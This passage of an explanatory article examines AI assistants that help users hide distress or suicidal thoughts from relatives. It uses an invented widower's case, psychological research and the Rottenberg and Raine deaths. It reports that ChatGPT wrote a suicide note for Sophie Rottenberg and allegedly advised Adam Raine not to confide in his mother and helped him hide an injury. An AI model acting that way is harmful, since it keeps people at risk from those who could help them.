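# AI assistants that help users hide distress from family and friends

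## How people hide distress, and where an assistant comes in

People often hide worry, loneliness or thoughts of suicide from those closest to them, and a common reason is that they don't want to upset a parent, partner or child. People now ask AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the writing tools in email and messaging apps) to word messages home, and some tell these assistants things they tell nobody else. A relative might then miss signs that something is wrong, because the person shared them only with the assistant or the assistant edited them out of a message. People disagree about what an assistant should do in these cases.

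Many people use AI in ways where this problem could arise. In Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025), a survey of 993 American adults, 45% used AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 20% had used AI for a narrower task, writing an email to someone. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), one in ten American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support. These figures cover messages and conversations of every kind, so they don't measure how many people use an assistant to hide distress.

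### The widower's message

In an invented example, a 74-year-old widower drafts a message to his daughter: "Hello love. Not sleeping much. Haven't been out since Tuesday. The house is very quiet." He asks an assistant to turn it into something cheerful so that she will not worry. He is not a typical user. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), 7% of Americans aged 65 and over used a chatbot every day, compared with 31% of those under 30.

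Three different situations could lie behind his draft:

- **The lonely week.** He is lonely this week, and that is all.
- **The low months.** He has been low for months, and this week is much like the others.
- **The wish not to wake.** Earlier in the same conversation, he told the assistant that he would rather not wake up.

The request and the draft are identical whether the user has had a lonely week, has felt low for months, or wishes not to wake up. An assistant that sees only the draft cannot tell the lonely week from the low months, and quite possibly the user's daughter could not either. When the user has told the assistant about wishing not to wake up, the assistant knows something the daughter does not, and it is what she would most want to know.

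Real parents do much the same without software. One parent in Nepal, interviewed for *Psychological distress among parents with emigrant offspring*, kept conversations with children abroad "as normal as possible" and left out health problems. Ruan, Zheng and Zhuang (2023), in *Everyday life experiences of Chinese community-dwelling oldest old who live alone*, interviewed 13 people aged 80 to 92, some of whom hid loneliness and minor falls from their families. One 88-year-old woman hid her loneliness both to spare her son worry and because he might ask her to move in, which she did not want. So a user who asks an assistant for a cheerful message may be protecting their own independence as well as the reader's feelings, and the assistant cannot tell the motive from the wording of the request.

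### Terms for hiding and telling

*Protective buffering* means hiding worries, denying concerns or giving way to spare a partner or relative distress. *Dyadic Coping in Couples* (Falconier and Kuhn, 2019) traces the idea to Coyne and Smith, who studied how couples responded after one partner had a heart attack. They contrasted it with active engagement, in which one partner draws the other into talking about what they think and feel. In that research, people buffer to help their partner cope, though most studies have found that it tends to do harm. The idea doesn't fit the widower's case exactly, since he is a parent rather than a spouse and the trouble he hides is his own.

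*Self-concealment* is a trait, a general tendency to keep distressing personal information from others, whereas buffering is something a person does towards someone in particular. Psychologists measure self-concealment with a ten-item questionnaire, scored from 10 to 50, that includes the statement "My secrets are too embarrassing to share with others". Blomqvist, Csizmazia and Van der Hallen (2025) stress in *Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy* that researchers often confuse the trait with the keeping of a particular secret. An earlier meta-analysis found that the two are loosely related, with a correlation of 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A man who sends his daughter a cheerful message to hide a bad week may still talk freely to his brother, but a man high in self-concealment may hide his distress from his brother and others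 too.

*Disclosure* means telling another person about one's distress or suicidal thoughts, so confiding in a chatbot does not count. Only 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them, according to earlier research cited in *The role of perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness in suicide disclosure likelihood* (McBride, Parrish and colleagues, 2026).

*Suicidal ideation* covers thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to active planning. It includes the widower's remark that he would rather not wake up. McBride and colleagues counted a wish to go to sleep and not wake up as passive ideation, at the mildest point of their clinical interview. *Understanding death wishes in later life* (Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, 2026) reports that estimates for older people centre on 3 to 4% but vary widely, largely because of how researchers ask the question.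 Loneliness and the feeling of being a burden recur in these studies, often in people with no psychiatric disorder, and the wishes come and go as health and company change. These findings are some reason not to treat every such remark as an emergency, but they don't justify ignoring one. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, which concerns a much younger group, lists ideation among the key predictors of later suicide attempts and deaths.

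*Perceived burdensomeness* is the belief that one is a burden and that others would be better off without one. *The interpersonal theory of suicide* (2010) proposes that the most dangerous suicidal desire arises when a person feels like a burden, feels that they do not belong, and has lost hope that either will change. McBride and colleagues asked 111 adults with psychiatric diagnoses to rate how likely they would be to tell each person in their social circle about any future suicidal thoughts. Those who felt more of a burden gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.36, or −0.25 once the researchers adjusted for depression). The link with not belonging was stronger (−0.50, or −0.43 with the same adjustment). Participants were asked only once, about an imagined future, so the study does not show that feeling like a burden causes people to stay silent. But it does make the widower's reason harder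 to interpret. A considerate father might write "So that she will not worry" after a dull week, but so might a man who has come to think his daughter would be better off without him.

### AI-mediated communication

When a program edits the widower's message before he sends it to his daughter, researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them, to accomplish that person's goals. It proposes several dimensions for describing a case, mainly how much the program changes, the medium it works in, what it optimises the message for, how far it acts without supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver. In the widower's case, the program works for the sender, on text, to make the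 message cheerful. It has little autonomy because he reads the result before sending it, but it could change anything from a comma to the whole message. The paper considers tools such as Gmail's suggested replies, which already leaned towards the overly positive, and notes that senders commonly do not disclose the program's part. It suggests that people might accept this in business, where everyone expects some strategy, but find it "inappropriately deceptive" between intimates, who expect more authenticity.

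The daughter, then, will probably not know that an assistant had a hand in the message. Would she suspect it? Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested this with 647 people, who read an email in one of four hypothetical scenarios and gave their impression of its sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had, some that it could be either, and some heard nothing about AI at all. A reader who reasoned about the odds would form a weighted average:

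impression when unsure = *p* × (impression if the sender wrote it) + (1 − *p*) × (impression if AI wrote it)

where *p* is the chance that the sender wrote it. With made-up numbers, a reader who would give the sender 8 out of 10 in the one case and 4 in the other, and who thinks both equally likely, should settle on 6. Participants who heard nothing about AI did no such discounting. Their impressions were virtually indistinguishable from those of people who knew that a human had written the email, as if *p* were 1. Yet 46% of the sample had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The experiment measured how people judge a sender's qualities, and nobody in it had to notice that a parent was unwell. Still, it gives little ground for hoping that the daughter will read a cheerful message with suspicion.

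Telling a daughter that AI helped write her father's cheerful message would be of limited help. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If the same holds for mood, a label would give her a reason to rely less on the cheerful words but no information about how he is.

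### Four kinds of involvement

An assistant can be involved in the widower's situation in at least four ways, which differ a good deal in what the daughter can still find out. The widower and the sample messages are invented.

*Incidental smoothing* happens when he asks only for polishing, meaning better wording, without asking for a change in meaning. The assistant returns, "Hello love, I haven't been sleeping too well and I've been having a quiet few days at home." The mention of Tuesday is gone, and the quiet house now sounds almost restful. He asked for neither change and may not notice them. His daughter still learns that he is sleeping badly and can ask about it, but she loses part of the *mental-health signal*, which is anything in his words or behaviour from which she could infer distress. In this case, she loses the clipped sentences and the count of days. How much is lost depends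 on the program and the signal. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had four freely downloadable models polish thousands of messages. They found that heavy rewriting removed much of the evidence of hostility and rudeness but considerably less of the evidence of distress.

*Requested reassurance* is what the father asks for in the example, a message that sounds better than he feels. Such messages vary in how honest they are. "Sleeping badly, but I'm looking forward to hearing your news" is cheerful and also true. "All well here! Having a lovely restful week" removes every fact in the draft and leaves his daughter with a false belief. She might have rung to check if she had heard nothing, but this message gives her a reason not to. However, the father knows exactly what he is sending, which he may not after a careless polish, and he could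 have written the same words himself.

In *coached concealment*, the assistant goes beyond the message and advises him on how to keep his daughter from finding out. If he only sends her a cheerful text, she could still find out by hearing his voice on the phone, visiting, or talking to a neighbour. Coaching helps him hide his distress in those situations too, and may give him ideas he would not have had. It also tends to last longer, which makes it harder to undo. He can correct one cheerful message the next day, but it is harder to admit to weeks of pretending.

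The assistant may also become the father's *sole confidant*, the only one he tells. This can happen without changing any message his daughter receives, and it strictly falls outside AI-mediated communication, since Hancock and colleagues exclude people's conversations with bots that represent nobody else. The daughter may lose a conversation that her father would otherwise have had with her. But he might never have told her anyway, or putting his distress into words for a machine might make it easier to tell her later. People have asked such questions about the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a young American woman who had confided in ChatGPT.

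These can occur together. The man who wishes not to wake confides first and then asks for the cheerful message, so an assistant that complies writes "all well" with his earlier remark still in the conversation. For the person who has had a lonely week, "all well" is a small social lie of a kind families tell constantly.

What the daughter loses also depends on what she would have received without an assistant. The widower might have sent his blunt draft, written something cheerful himself, or given up and sent nothing. He had already typed the honest version, which is at least evidence that he could have sent it.

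### Three views of what the assistant should do

One view is that the assistant should write the message as asked. The man is an adult, and deciding what to tell his children is an ordinary part of running his own life. A letter-writer or a friend who writes well would help him without asking how he sleeps, and an assistant that hesitates over a white lie is treating loneliness as a symptom.

The opposing view is that assistants should not help people hide distress. The daughter has a stake in knowing, and she may be the person best able to help. Families rely on noticing the line in a message that prompts a phone call, and an assistant that smooths over such lines for millions of users could weaken this informal safeguard.

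A view between these is that the assistant should help but speak up to the user. It would write the cheerful message and also tell him privately that sleeping badly and not getting out since Tuesday sound hard, or offer a version that keeps one true sentence. He would still decide what to send, but he would have had a response to what he wrote.

People disagree partly because they hold different values about how much a grown child is entitled to know, but much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for writing the message as asked is much stronger if buffering spares the daughter and does her father little harm. It is also stronger if families usually miss distress even in unedited messages, because then the assistant's edits remove little that would have helped. The opposing case depends on whether editing removes signals that a relative would have noticed and acted on. It also relies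 on the idea that confiding in a chatbot replaces telling a person, though for some people it might be a rehearsal for doing so. Speaking up to the user is worth the intrusion only if people in the widower's position sometimes change what they send, or whom they tell, as a result. His wish not to wake up also raises the possibility of *escalation*, in which the assistant passes its concern to a human such as a relative, a reviewer or an emergency service. It is also a factual question whether escalation brings help sooner or teaches people like him to stop mentioning such things to the assistant as well.

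## The view that the assistant should write the message as asked

People who think the assistant should simply write the widower's message argue first that the news is his to tell. He also knows whether his daughter has troubles of her own and how she reacted the last time he was ill, while the assistant has only a few lines of text to go on. So even someone who cared only about the outcome, and not about his privacy, would have a reason to leave the decision to him.

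On this view, the words also belong to the user, even if the assistant writes them. People often want help with intimate writing, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, treats such help as ordinary work. In one example, a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, and the recommended reply asks what tone the user would like and whether there are any memories to include. The document describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and lets them override many of its rules, partly to avoid paternalism.

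Defenders of compliance also think it is unfair to question the widower or refuse his request. An assistant will probably help someone sound more delighted with a present than she was, without asking any questions. The widower would be treated differently because he is sad, and defenders don't think a sad adult should have to justify his letters to software.

### Why people hide distress

The claim that the user knows best depends partly on people having good reasons to hide distress. They give several reasons, including wanting to spare others.

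Independence matters most in the interviews with Chinese people in their eighties and nineties who live alone. Ruan and colleagues interpreted participants' silence about bad news as part of a struggle to stay independent. The 88-year-old who didn't want to be asked to move in with her son had three children in her own city, and the study lists her family relationships as healthy, so she probably wasn't afraid of unkindness. Other participants explained what they would lose by moving in with family. One didn't want to give up her own way of eating, and another found she had to choose her words carefully around her daughter-in-law. For these women, an honest message could start a conversation about leaving home.

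An 80-year-old widow in the same study had a daughter who had settled in the United States many years earlier. Her rule was "reporting only what is good while concealing what is unpleasant", because her daughter could do nothing practical from there and would only worry. She told the interviewer that her rheumatoid arthritis had flared up two days earlier, so badly that she couldn't get out of bed, and that she had felt helpless and exhausted. Following her rule would have meant keeping this from her daughter.

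Ruan and colleagues thought silence was sensible for their participants, who mostly hid things they considered minor and believed they could handle alone. But they also recommended that community nurses check these people's risk of falling and give them somebody else to tell. All but two of the participants were women, and all came from two cities in a wealthy province. The study is good evidence that people can have thought-out motives for hiding distress, but nobody followed the participants afterwards to see whether hiding it turned out well.

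Other people hide distress because their families have reacted badly before. For *Older Persons' Experiences of Depressive Ill-Health and Family Support* (2013), Lyberg, Holm and colleagues interviewed 29 Norwegians aged 60 to 91 with long-term depression or another mood disorder. Many described relatives who were ashamed of their illness, didn't visit them in psychiatric hospital or left them out of family occasions. One mother called her relationship with her children fantastic, yet said she couldn't tell them everything if they were to stay "on polite terms". An assistant can't tell from a draft how the user's family would react to the truth.

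Shame also leads people to hide problems from clinicians. In two online surveys reported in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, about seven in ten of the people who had kept abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts from a clinician gave embarrassment as a reason. Some men also fear that admitting to suicidal thoughts will make them seem less masculine, according to *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of research in general practice.

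Some people also hide distress because they fear being taken to hospital by force. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 98 popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors. In 31 of the 90 videos that gave a reason for lying, the creators presented honesty as something that gets punished, usually with a stay in hospital, and nine described being hospitalised after telling the truth. Another 28 videos were about managing other people's feelings and impressions, and in eight videos the creators didn't want their parents to know about their symptoms. The researchers chose videos by search term and popularity, so these proportions don't describe patients in general.

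Uncertainty about reporting rules can alone keep someone quiet. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, who was studying away from home, held back from a university counsellor because they didn't know the local reporting laws. The same fear applies to relatives, since a daughter can ring a doctor or an ambulance.

Some of these fears will turn out to be wrong. Defenders of compliance can accept that, because their argument depends only on the user being a better judge of the family than the assistant is. That seems true of the 88-year-old, but it is less clear for someone who expects rejection because of their low mood.

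### Secrecy before chatbots

Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in the *New York Times* that the chatbot had catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker and professor who specialises in suicide, responded in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) on her website, Speaking of Suicide. She finds it unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy, because people have long confided such things to diaries, unsent letters and prayers.

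Freedenthal writes partly from experience. At 25 she wrote her parents a suicide note, which they never had reason to read. In it she told them, "I kept this to myself on purpose." She hoped that if they suspected nothing, they would be angry with her rather than with themselves. She also feared that others would judge her harshly, but they didn't when she finally reached out. She also cites an 1865 medical study that described patients who stopped voicing suicidal thoughts once they noticed that doing so got them watched.

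For the same reason, Freedenthal expects far fewer suicidal people to confide in ChatGPT if it starts notifying the police, hotline staff or other people. This is her main warning. She thinks the change could be a serious loss for people who can't, or feel they can't, tell another person, though some critics would welcome it. She would rather they confided in a chatbot than in nobody, provided that it never encourages suicide or advises on it and that its responses help the person stay alive. ChatGPT could urge Sophie to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people who loved her, as Reiley says it did, only because Sophie was talking to it.

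This is a prediction, and Freedenthal offers no figures on chatbot users. The closest evidence is about therapy. *When the clinician becomes the manager* reports that, in an earlier study, most clients who hid suicidal thoughts feared consequences such as involuntary hospitalisation. People would plausibly hide such thoughts from a chatbot that reports its users, for the same reason.

Her argument is about reporting users, so applying it to the widower's letter takes a further step. Defenders of compliance would say that his draft may be the only place where he has written down how he is. If the assistant refuses or lectures him, he may tell it less next time, and then nobody will know how he is really doing. That could well happen, but the effect is probably smaller than with reporting, because a refused letter is much less frightening than a police officer at the door.

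Freedenthal also concedes that a diary doesn't reply. A diary also can't write a convincing letter to someone's daughter. People have long hidden distress without an assistant, but they might hide it more often, or for longer, when an assistant makes it easy. Her case is therefore a stronger defence of letting people confide in an assistant than of having it write "all well" for them.

### Whose assertion it is

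An obvious objection is that an honest assistant shouldn't write false sentences. OpenAI's rules forbid its assistant to tell even white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the assistant may not assure him that she will. It seems odd that the same assistant could write "All well here!" for a man who is not well.

The usual reply is that the assistant would be lying in the first case but not in the second. In the first, it would be making a claim to the worried boyfriend, who might believe it. In the second, the widower knows that his week was not restful, so the draft doesn't deceive him. The assistant never addresses his daughter, and if he sends the message, he is the one telling her that he is fine.

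The philosophical idea of *proxy assertion*, in which one party's words count as a statement by somebody else, fits this case. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take an example from the philosopher Nickel. A father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She does the talking, but the request is his and he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne doubt that this explains ordinary conversations with chatbots, because usually no one is responsible for the chatbot's words as the father is for his daughter's. The widower, however, is responsible for the assistant's words, because he asks for the message, reads it and sends it under his own name.

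They also discuss a test, proposed by Butlin and Viebahn, that supports the same conclusion. Under this test, a speaker can assert something only if listeners can sanction them for false statements, so losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. If the widower's daughter finds out that he was miserable, she will trust him less, and that will matter to him rather than to the assistant.

How far the argument applies depends on how much freedom the assistant has. Williams and Bayne distinguish a proxy who reads from a script from one who is free to interpret and speak for somebody. A proxy with that freedom arguably makes their own claims about what the other person believes. The widower asked for something cheerful, and the assistant came up with "a lovely restful week". He makes the phrase his own by reading and sending it. But suppose he sets the assistant to answer his daughter's texts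 automatically, and it tells her that he is well when he hasn't yet seen her question. He has then asserted very little himself. The same is true to some extent if the assistant carelessly drops the mention of Tuesday while polishing his message and he doesn't notice.

OpenAI's rules are also stricter than this argument suggests. By default, the assistant should not mislead third parties any more than it should mislead the user. A user can lift that default, but only with an explicit instruction. The widower specified the tone and purpose but never asked for invented facts. On a cautious reading, the assistant could write that he is looking forward to her news but would leave out the restful week unless he asks for something of that kind. The rules do allow invented statistics in a satirical article because nobody expects the truth there, but a daughter does expect it in a message from her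 father.

Even if the lie is entirely the widower's, the assistant has helped with it. A person who drafts a fraudulent letter for somebody else has done wrong without asserting anything. Defenders of compliance accept this but reply that fraud takes something from the reader, whereas the widower is only withholding something he had the right to keep private. So, by the argument about assertion, the assistant is not lying, but whether it should help depends on how the message affects the people involved.

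### Where the case is weakest

The man who has said he would rather not wake up is a hard case for this view. It relies on his judgement of what his daughter should hear, and distress can distort that judgement. One woman in the Norwegian study was alone at her holiday home, afraid of losing control and killing herself, when her son happened to arrive. They had a long talk, and the next morning he told her he had arranged for her to see a doctor that day. She doubted she would have gone on her own. "You lose your perspective on things when you are depressed," she told Lyberg and colleagues. If her son had only had a cheerful text from her, he might not have seen how serious it was.

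Defenders reply that being depressed is different from being unable to make decisions. Most of the Norwegian participants had lived with mental health problems for many years and had thought hard about what to tell their children. An assistant that took low mood as a sign of bad judgement would overrule all of them based on a few sentences. Defenders also argue that the daughter learns nothing if the assistant refuses, and her father can still write a cheerful message himself. This last argument holds only if he would have written one, and his honest draft is some reason to doubt that.

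Defenders can also say that the assistant can write the message and still respond to the man himself. Freedenthal's defence of confiding depends on the chatbot responding well. OpenAI tells its models to mention a concern briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. A defender who agrees would want the assistant to say something to the man as well as write the message, but would still let him decide what to tell his daughter.

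The view is hardest to defend when people hide suicidal thoughts because they don't want anyone to stop them. Freedenthal acknowledges that such people exist. A reassuring message from one of them keeps help away. Reiley says that ChatGPT also helped Sophie compose her suicide note, and a rule that the assistant should write whatever private words a user asks for would cover that too. Defenders can reply that the right to keep an ordinary bad week private never extended this far, and that an assistant should respond to the danger if it recognises such a purpose. This is a sensible limit, but it requires the assistant to work out from the conversation why somebody wants a message, and much of the case for compliance was based on the claim that it can't do this reliably.

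The argument is about adults running their own lives, so children are a different problem. *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) surveyed 154 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of the people they had not told about this history, each picked the one they most often confided in about other things. About a third picked a parent, and most of the others picked another relative or a friend. They rated possible reasons for their silence from 0 to 4. Not wanting to worry the person had the highest average (3.17), ahead of fear of being judged (2.53), of making the person angry (2.07) and of being hospitalised (1.86). So not wanting to worry someone, which sounds considerate in a 74-year-old, is also a common motive among teenagers, who often depend on a parent to get them treatment.

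Most defenders would probably not apply the view to minors. OpenAI has separate rules for them, and *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that call for extra care. Still, a teenager who expects an angry parent is sometimes right. Spears and colleagues argue that not confiding in a particular person can be adaptive, and most of their participants had told somebody else. The researchers add, however, that friends may not know how to help. Their findings are a reason to be careful about forcing a teenager to tell a parent, but a much weaker reason to write the parent a false reassurance.

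Finally, relatives act on what they hear. If the widower writes that he has had a lovely week, his daughter may put off a visit, or tell her brother that there is no need to ring. She would then be deciding how to use her own time based on false information, and the principle that adults should run their own lives applies to her as well as to him.

Defenders answer that no one is owed a full account of a parent's week, and that true reports have drawbacks too. The 88-year-old's son might have pressed her to move if he had known the truth. This argument is fairly convincing for a routine message, but much less so when a daughter asks because she has to decide something, such as whether to cancel a trip. A false "I'm fine" then leads her to do something she would not have done if she had known, which makes it more like the fraudulent letter. It also matters what she could have done with the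 truth. The widow with arthritis had a daughter on another continent, who could not have helped her out of bed that morning, but a daughter living twenty minutes away could have.

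## The view that assistants should not help distress stay hidden

People who hold the opposing view start with the daughter, who may have little except her father's messages to go on between visits. If a message worried her, she could drive over and arrange a doctor, as the Norwegian woman's son did, or keep her father company for a weekend. If he writes that all is well when it isn't, she never learns that she had a reason to go.

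These critics mostly accept that the father may keep his troubles to himself. They object to a helper making that easier, especially one that knows more than his daughter does. Suppose he had asked a neighbour to write the message, and had told her he would rather not wake up. She might refuse to write that he had had a lovely, restful week. Even if she wrote it, she would know what he had said, and could look in on him the next morning or ring his daughter. If an assistant writes the same sentence, there is still no other person who knows what he said.

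A request for help with hiding distress may also reflect only part of what a person wants. Sophie Rottenberg hid how ill she was for months, but she once told her parents she was suicidal. Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, allegedly hid his suicide attempts from his family but also tried to get his mother to notice one. If people often waver like this, an assistant that helps them hide their distress respects only what they want at that moment, and on another day they might want the opposite. The argument applies to some extent even to the widower, who typed the honest version of his message before he asked for the cheerful one.

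### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (New York Times, 2025). She also shared the nearly 1,800-page log of them with the American broadcaster NPR, and MPR News published NPR's report in August 2026 as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*.

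Sophie left her job as a health policy analyst in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she was anxious and sleeping badly, which her parents attributed to job hunting. She moved in with them in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has suffered from it, helped her find a therapist, and both parents put her in touch with doctors about some physical symptoms. She died in early February 2025, while they were still looking for a diagnosis. Her best friend found the ChatGPT log on her laptop five months later.

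In much of the log, Sophie asked for recipes, help with job applications and names for a puppy. But she had also used a popular prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist named Harry, and she told Harry that she sometimes had suicidal thoughts. In early November she wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, though she didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. She said that she was seeing a therapist but wasn't telling her the truth. She wrote that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and didn't plan to.

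ChatGPT gave her much sound advice. It recommended professional help and possibly medication, the US suicide helpline 988, and a safety plan (a written list of triggers, ways of coping and people to call). It advised her to limit her access to anything she might use to harm herself. When she wrote about Thanksgiving, it urged her to reach out to someone "right now, if you can". The log also contains gratitude lists, advice on hydration and detailed instructions for a breathing exercise. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points.

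In December Sophie told her parents that she was suicidal. She described dark feelings but presented the crisis as temporary, telling them, "Mom and Dad, you don't have to worry." This was protective buffering. Her parents now knew she was in danger but not how serious it was, and they had apparently not heard about the plan she had described to ChatGPT a month earlier. According to Reiley, the therapist did not know that Sophie was suicidal.

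ChatGPT also helped with the note Sophie left. In her essay, Reiley wrote that Sophie had asked it to improve the note and find words that would minimise her parents' pain. By NPR's account, ChatGPT refused the first two times Sophie asked it to write a suicide note and wrote one the third time. Her mother had thought the note didn't sound like Sophie, and understood why only after the log turned up.

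Reiley doesn't think the chatbot killed her daughter, but she believes it catered to Sophie's wish to hide the worst, which made it harder for other people to see how bad things were. She told NPR that without ChatGPT there would probably have been more "spillover" into Sophie's relationships with real people. The idea seems to be that distress with no outlet eventually reaches a friend or parent, whereas a chatbot available all night can absorb enough of it that nobody else notices.

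The published parts of the log support some of this view. ChatGPT helped Sophie write a note meant to make her death easier on her family, and few people would defend that. It also failed to follow up when she said she was keeping things from her therapist. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR and thought Sophie's silence "really warranted an exploration of why". She saw a lot of shame in what Sophie wrote, which ChatGPT neither recognised nor questioned.

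But neither Reiley nor NPR quotes ChatGPT advising Sophie to keep quiet, and it told her more than once to talk to someone. For most of those months it was her only confidant, and it failed to lead her to anyone else. Freedenthal's reply to Reiley was roughly that one could say the same of a diary.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine make the more serious allegation that ChatGPT discouraged their son Adam from letting his family know about his distress. Adam died in April 2025, and they sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes his chats at length.

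Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything. He later told it that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts. After one attempt, he asked whether people would notice a visible injury, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested a way to make it less noticeable. He then wrote that he had tried to get his mother to see the injury, but she had said nothing. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was not invisible to it.

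A few days later, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly told him that for now it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It offered to help him think about who might be safest to talk to in real life, but it also offered to keep the matter between them.

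If the quotations are fair, ChatGPT coached Adam to hide his distress when he had just said he wanted somebody to find out. People who think users should decide what their relatives hear have as much reason as anyone else to object to these replies, because they went against his own wish.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI had far more information than they did. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. His parents learned of the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death. Shortly before he died, he told ChatGPT that he didn't want them to think they had done something wrong, and it allegedly offered to help him write them a letter.

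OpenAI denies that it is responsible. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times. OpenAI added that Adam had told ChatGPT that people in his life ignored his repeated cries for help. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company also told the court that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also referred PolitiFact to a statement that the lawsuit quotes selectively from his chats. The company has given the court the full transcripts under seal. A lawyer for the family called it disingenuous to shift liability.

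Both accounts could be accurate. Over thousands of chats, a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still, on one night in March, advise a boy against talking to his mother. A count of referrals doesn't show which message influenced him, and outsiders can't check how typical the quoted replies were while the transcripts are sealed.

OpenAI's point about the ignored cries for help is awkward for both sides. If Adam was right, people around him missed his signals, so ChatGPT was not the only obstacle to his getting help. But advice to stay silent seems especially dangerous for someone who has tried to be noticed and feels he failed. We also have only Adam's account, and his mother may not have seen his injury rather than ignored him.

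The case is still before the San Francisco court. Early in 2026 a judge there coordinated it with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December. The families do not yet know whether the law can hold an AI developer responsible, the subject of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

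Eight American states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, but secrecy from relatives doesn't seem to be central to their complaints. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states also allege that ChatGPT has promoted suicide or failed to discourage it, and that its flattery and imitation of emotion make users dependent. Bernard and Hendrix don't list discouraging users from telling their families among the harms in the complaints.

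### Whether either death was preventable

ChatGPT helped Sophie with her note and, if the Raines' quotations are fair, advised Adam against confiding in his mother. This doesn't show that either of them would otherwise have lived, because they would have had to tell somebody more than they did, and doing so would have had to save them.

Sophie's story gives reason to doubt both points. She hid her suicidal thoughts from her in-person therapist, and Reiley suspects this was because she feared being put in hospital. She then told her parents about them in December, while she was still confiding in ChatGPT. By then she was living with two attentive parents, one an expert on depression, and was seeing doctors as well as the therapist. Her family might have acted differently if they had known about the plan. Reiley writes that a human therapist who heard what Harry heard might have pressed for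 inpatient treatment, but that nobody can know whether that would have saved her daughter.

The argument that telling someone would have helped is somewhat stronger for Adam, because he wrote that he wanted someone to stop him, but nobody can know what would have happened after that night.

Justifying a rule for assistants doesn't require proof that any one death was preventable, because the rule applies to so many people. OpenAI has reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. MPR News puts that at over 1.35 million people, based on 900 million users. If, to use invented numbers, 55% of them would tell a relative or friend if they had no chatbot, but only 54% do when they have one, about 13,500 more people would stay silent. If chatbots instead raised the figure to 56%, about 13,500 more would speak up.

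A small average effect could matter a great deal, whether it helps or harms people, but tragedies are a poor guide to which it does. Chat logs tend to be found when a family searches a laptop after a death, and not when a woman takes ChatGPT's advice and calls her sister.

### How products from 2026 respond

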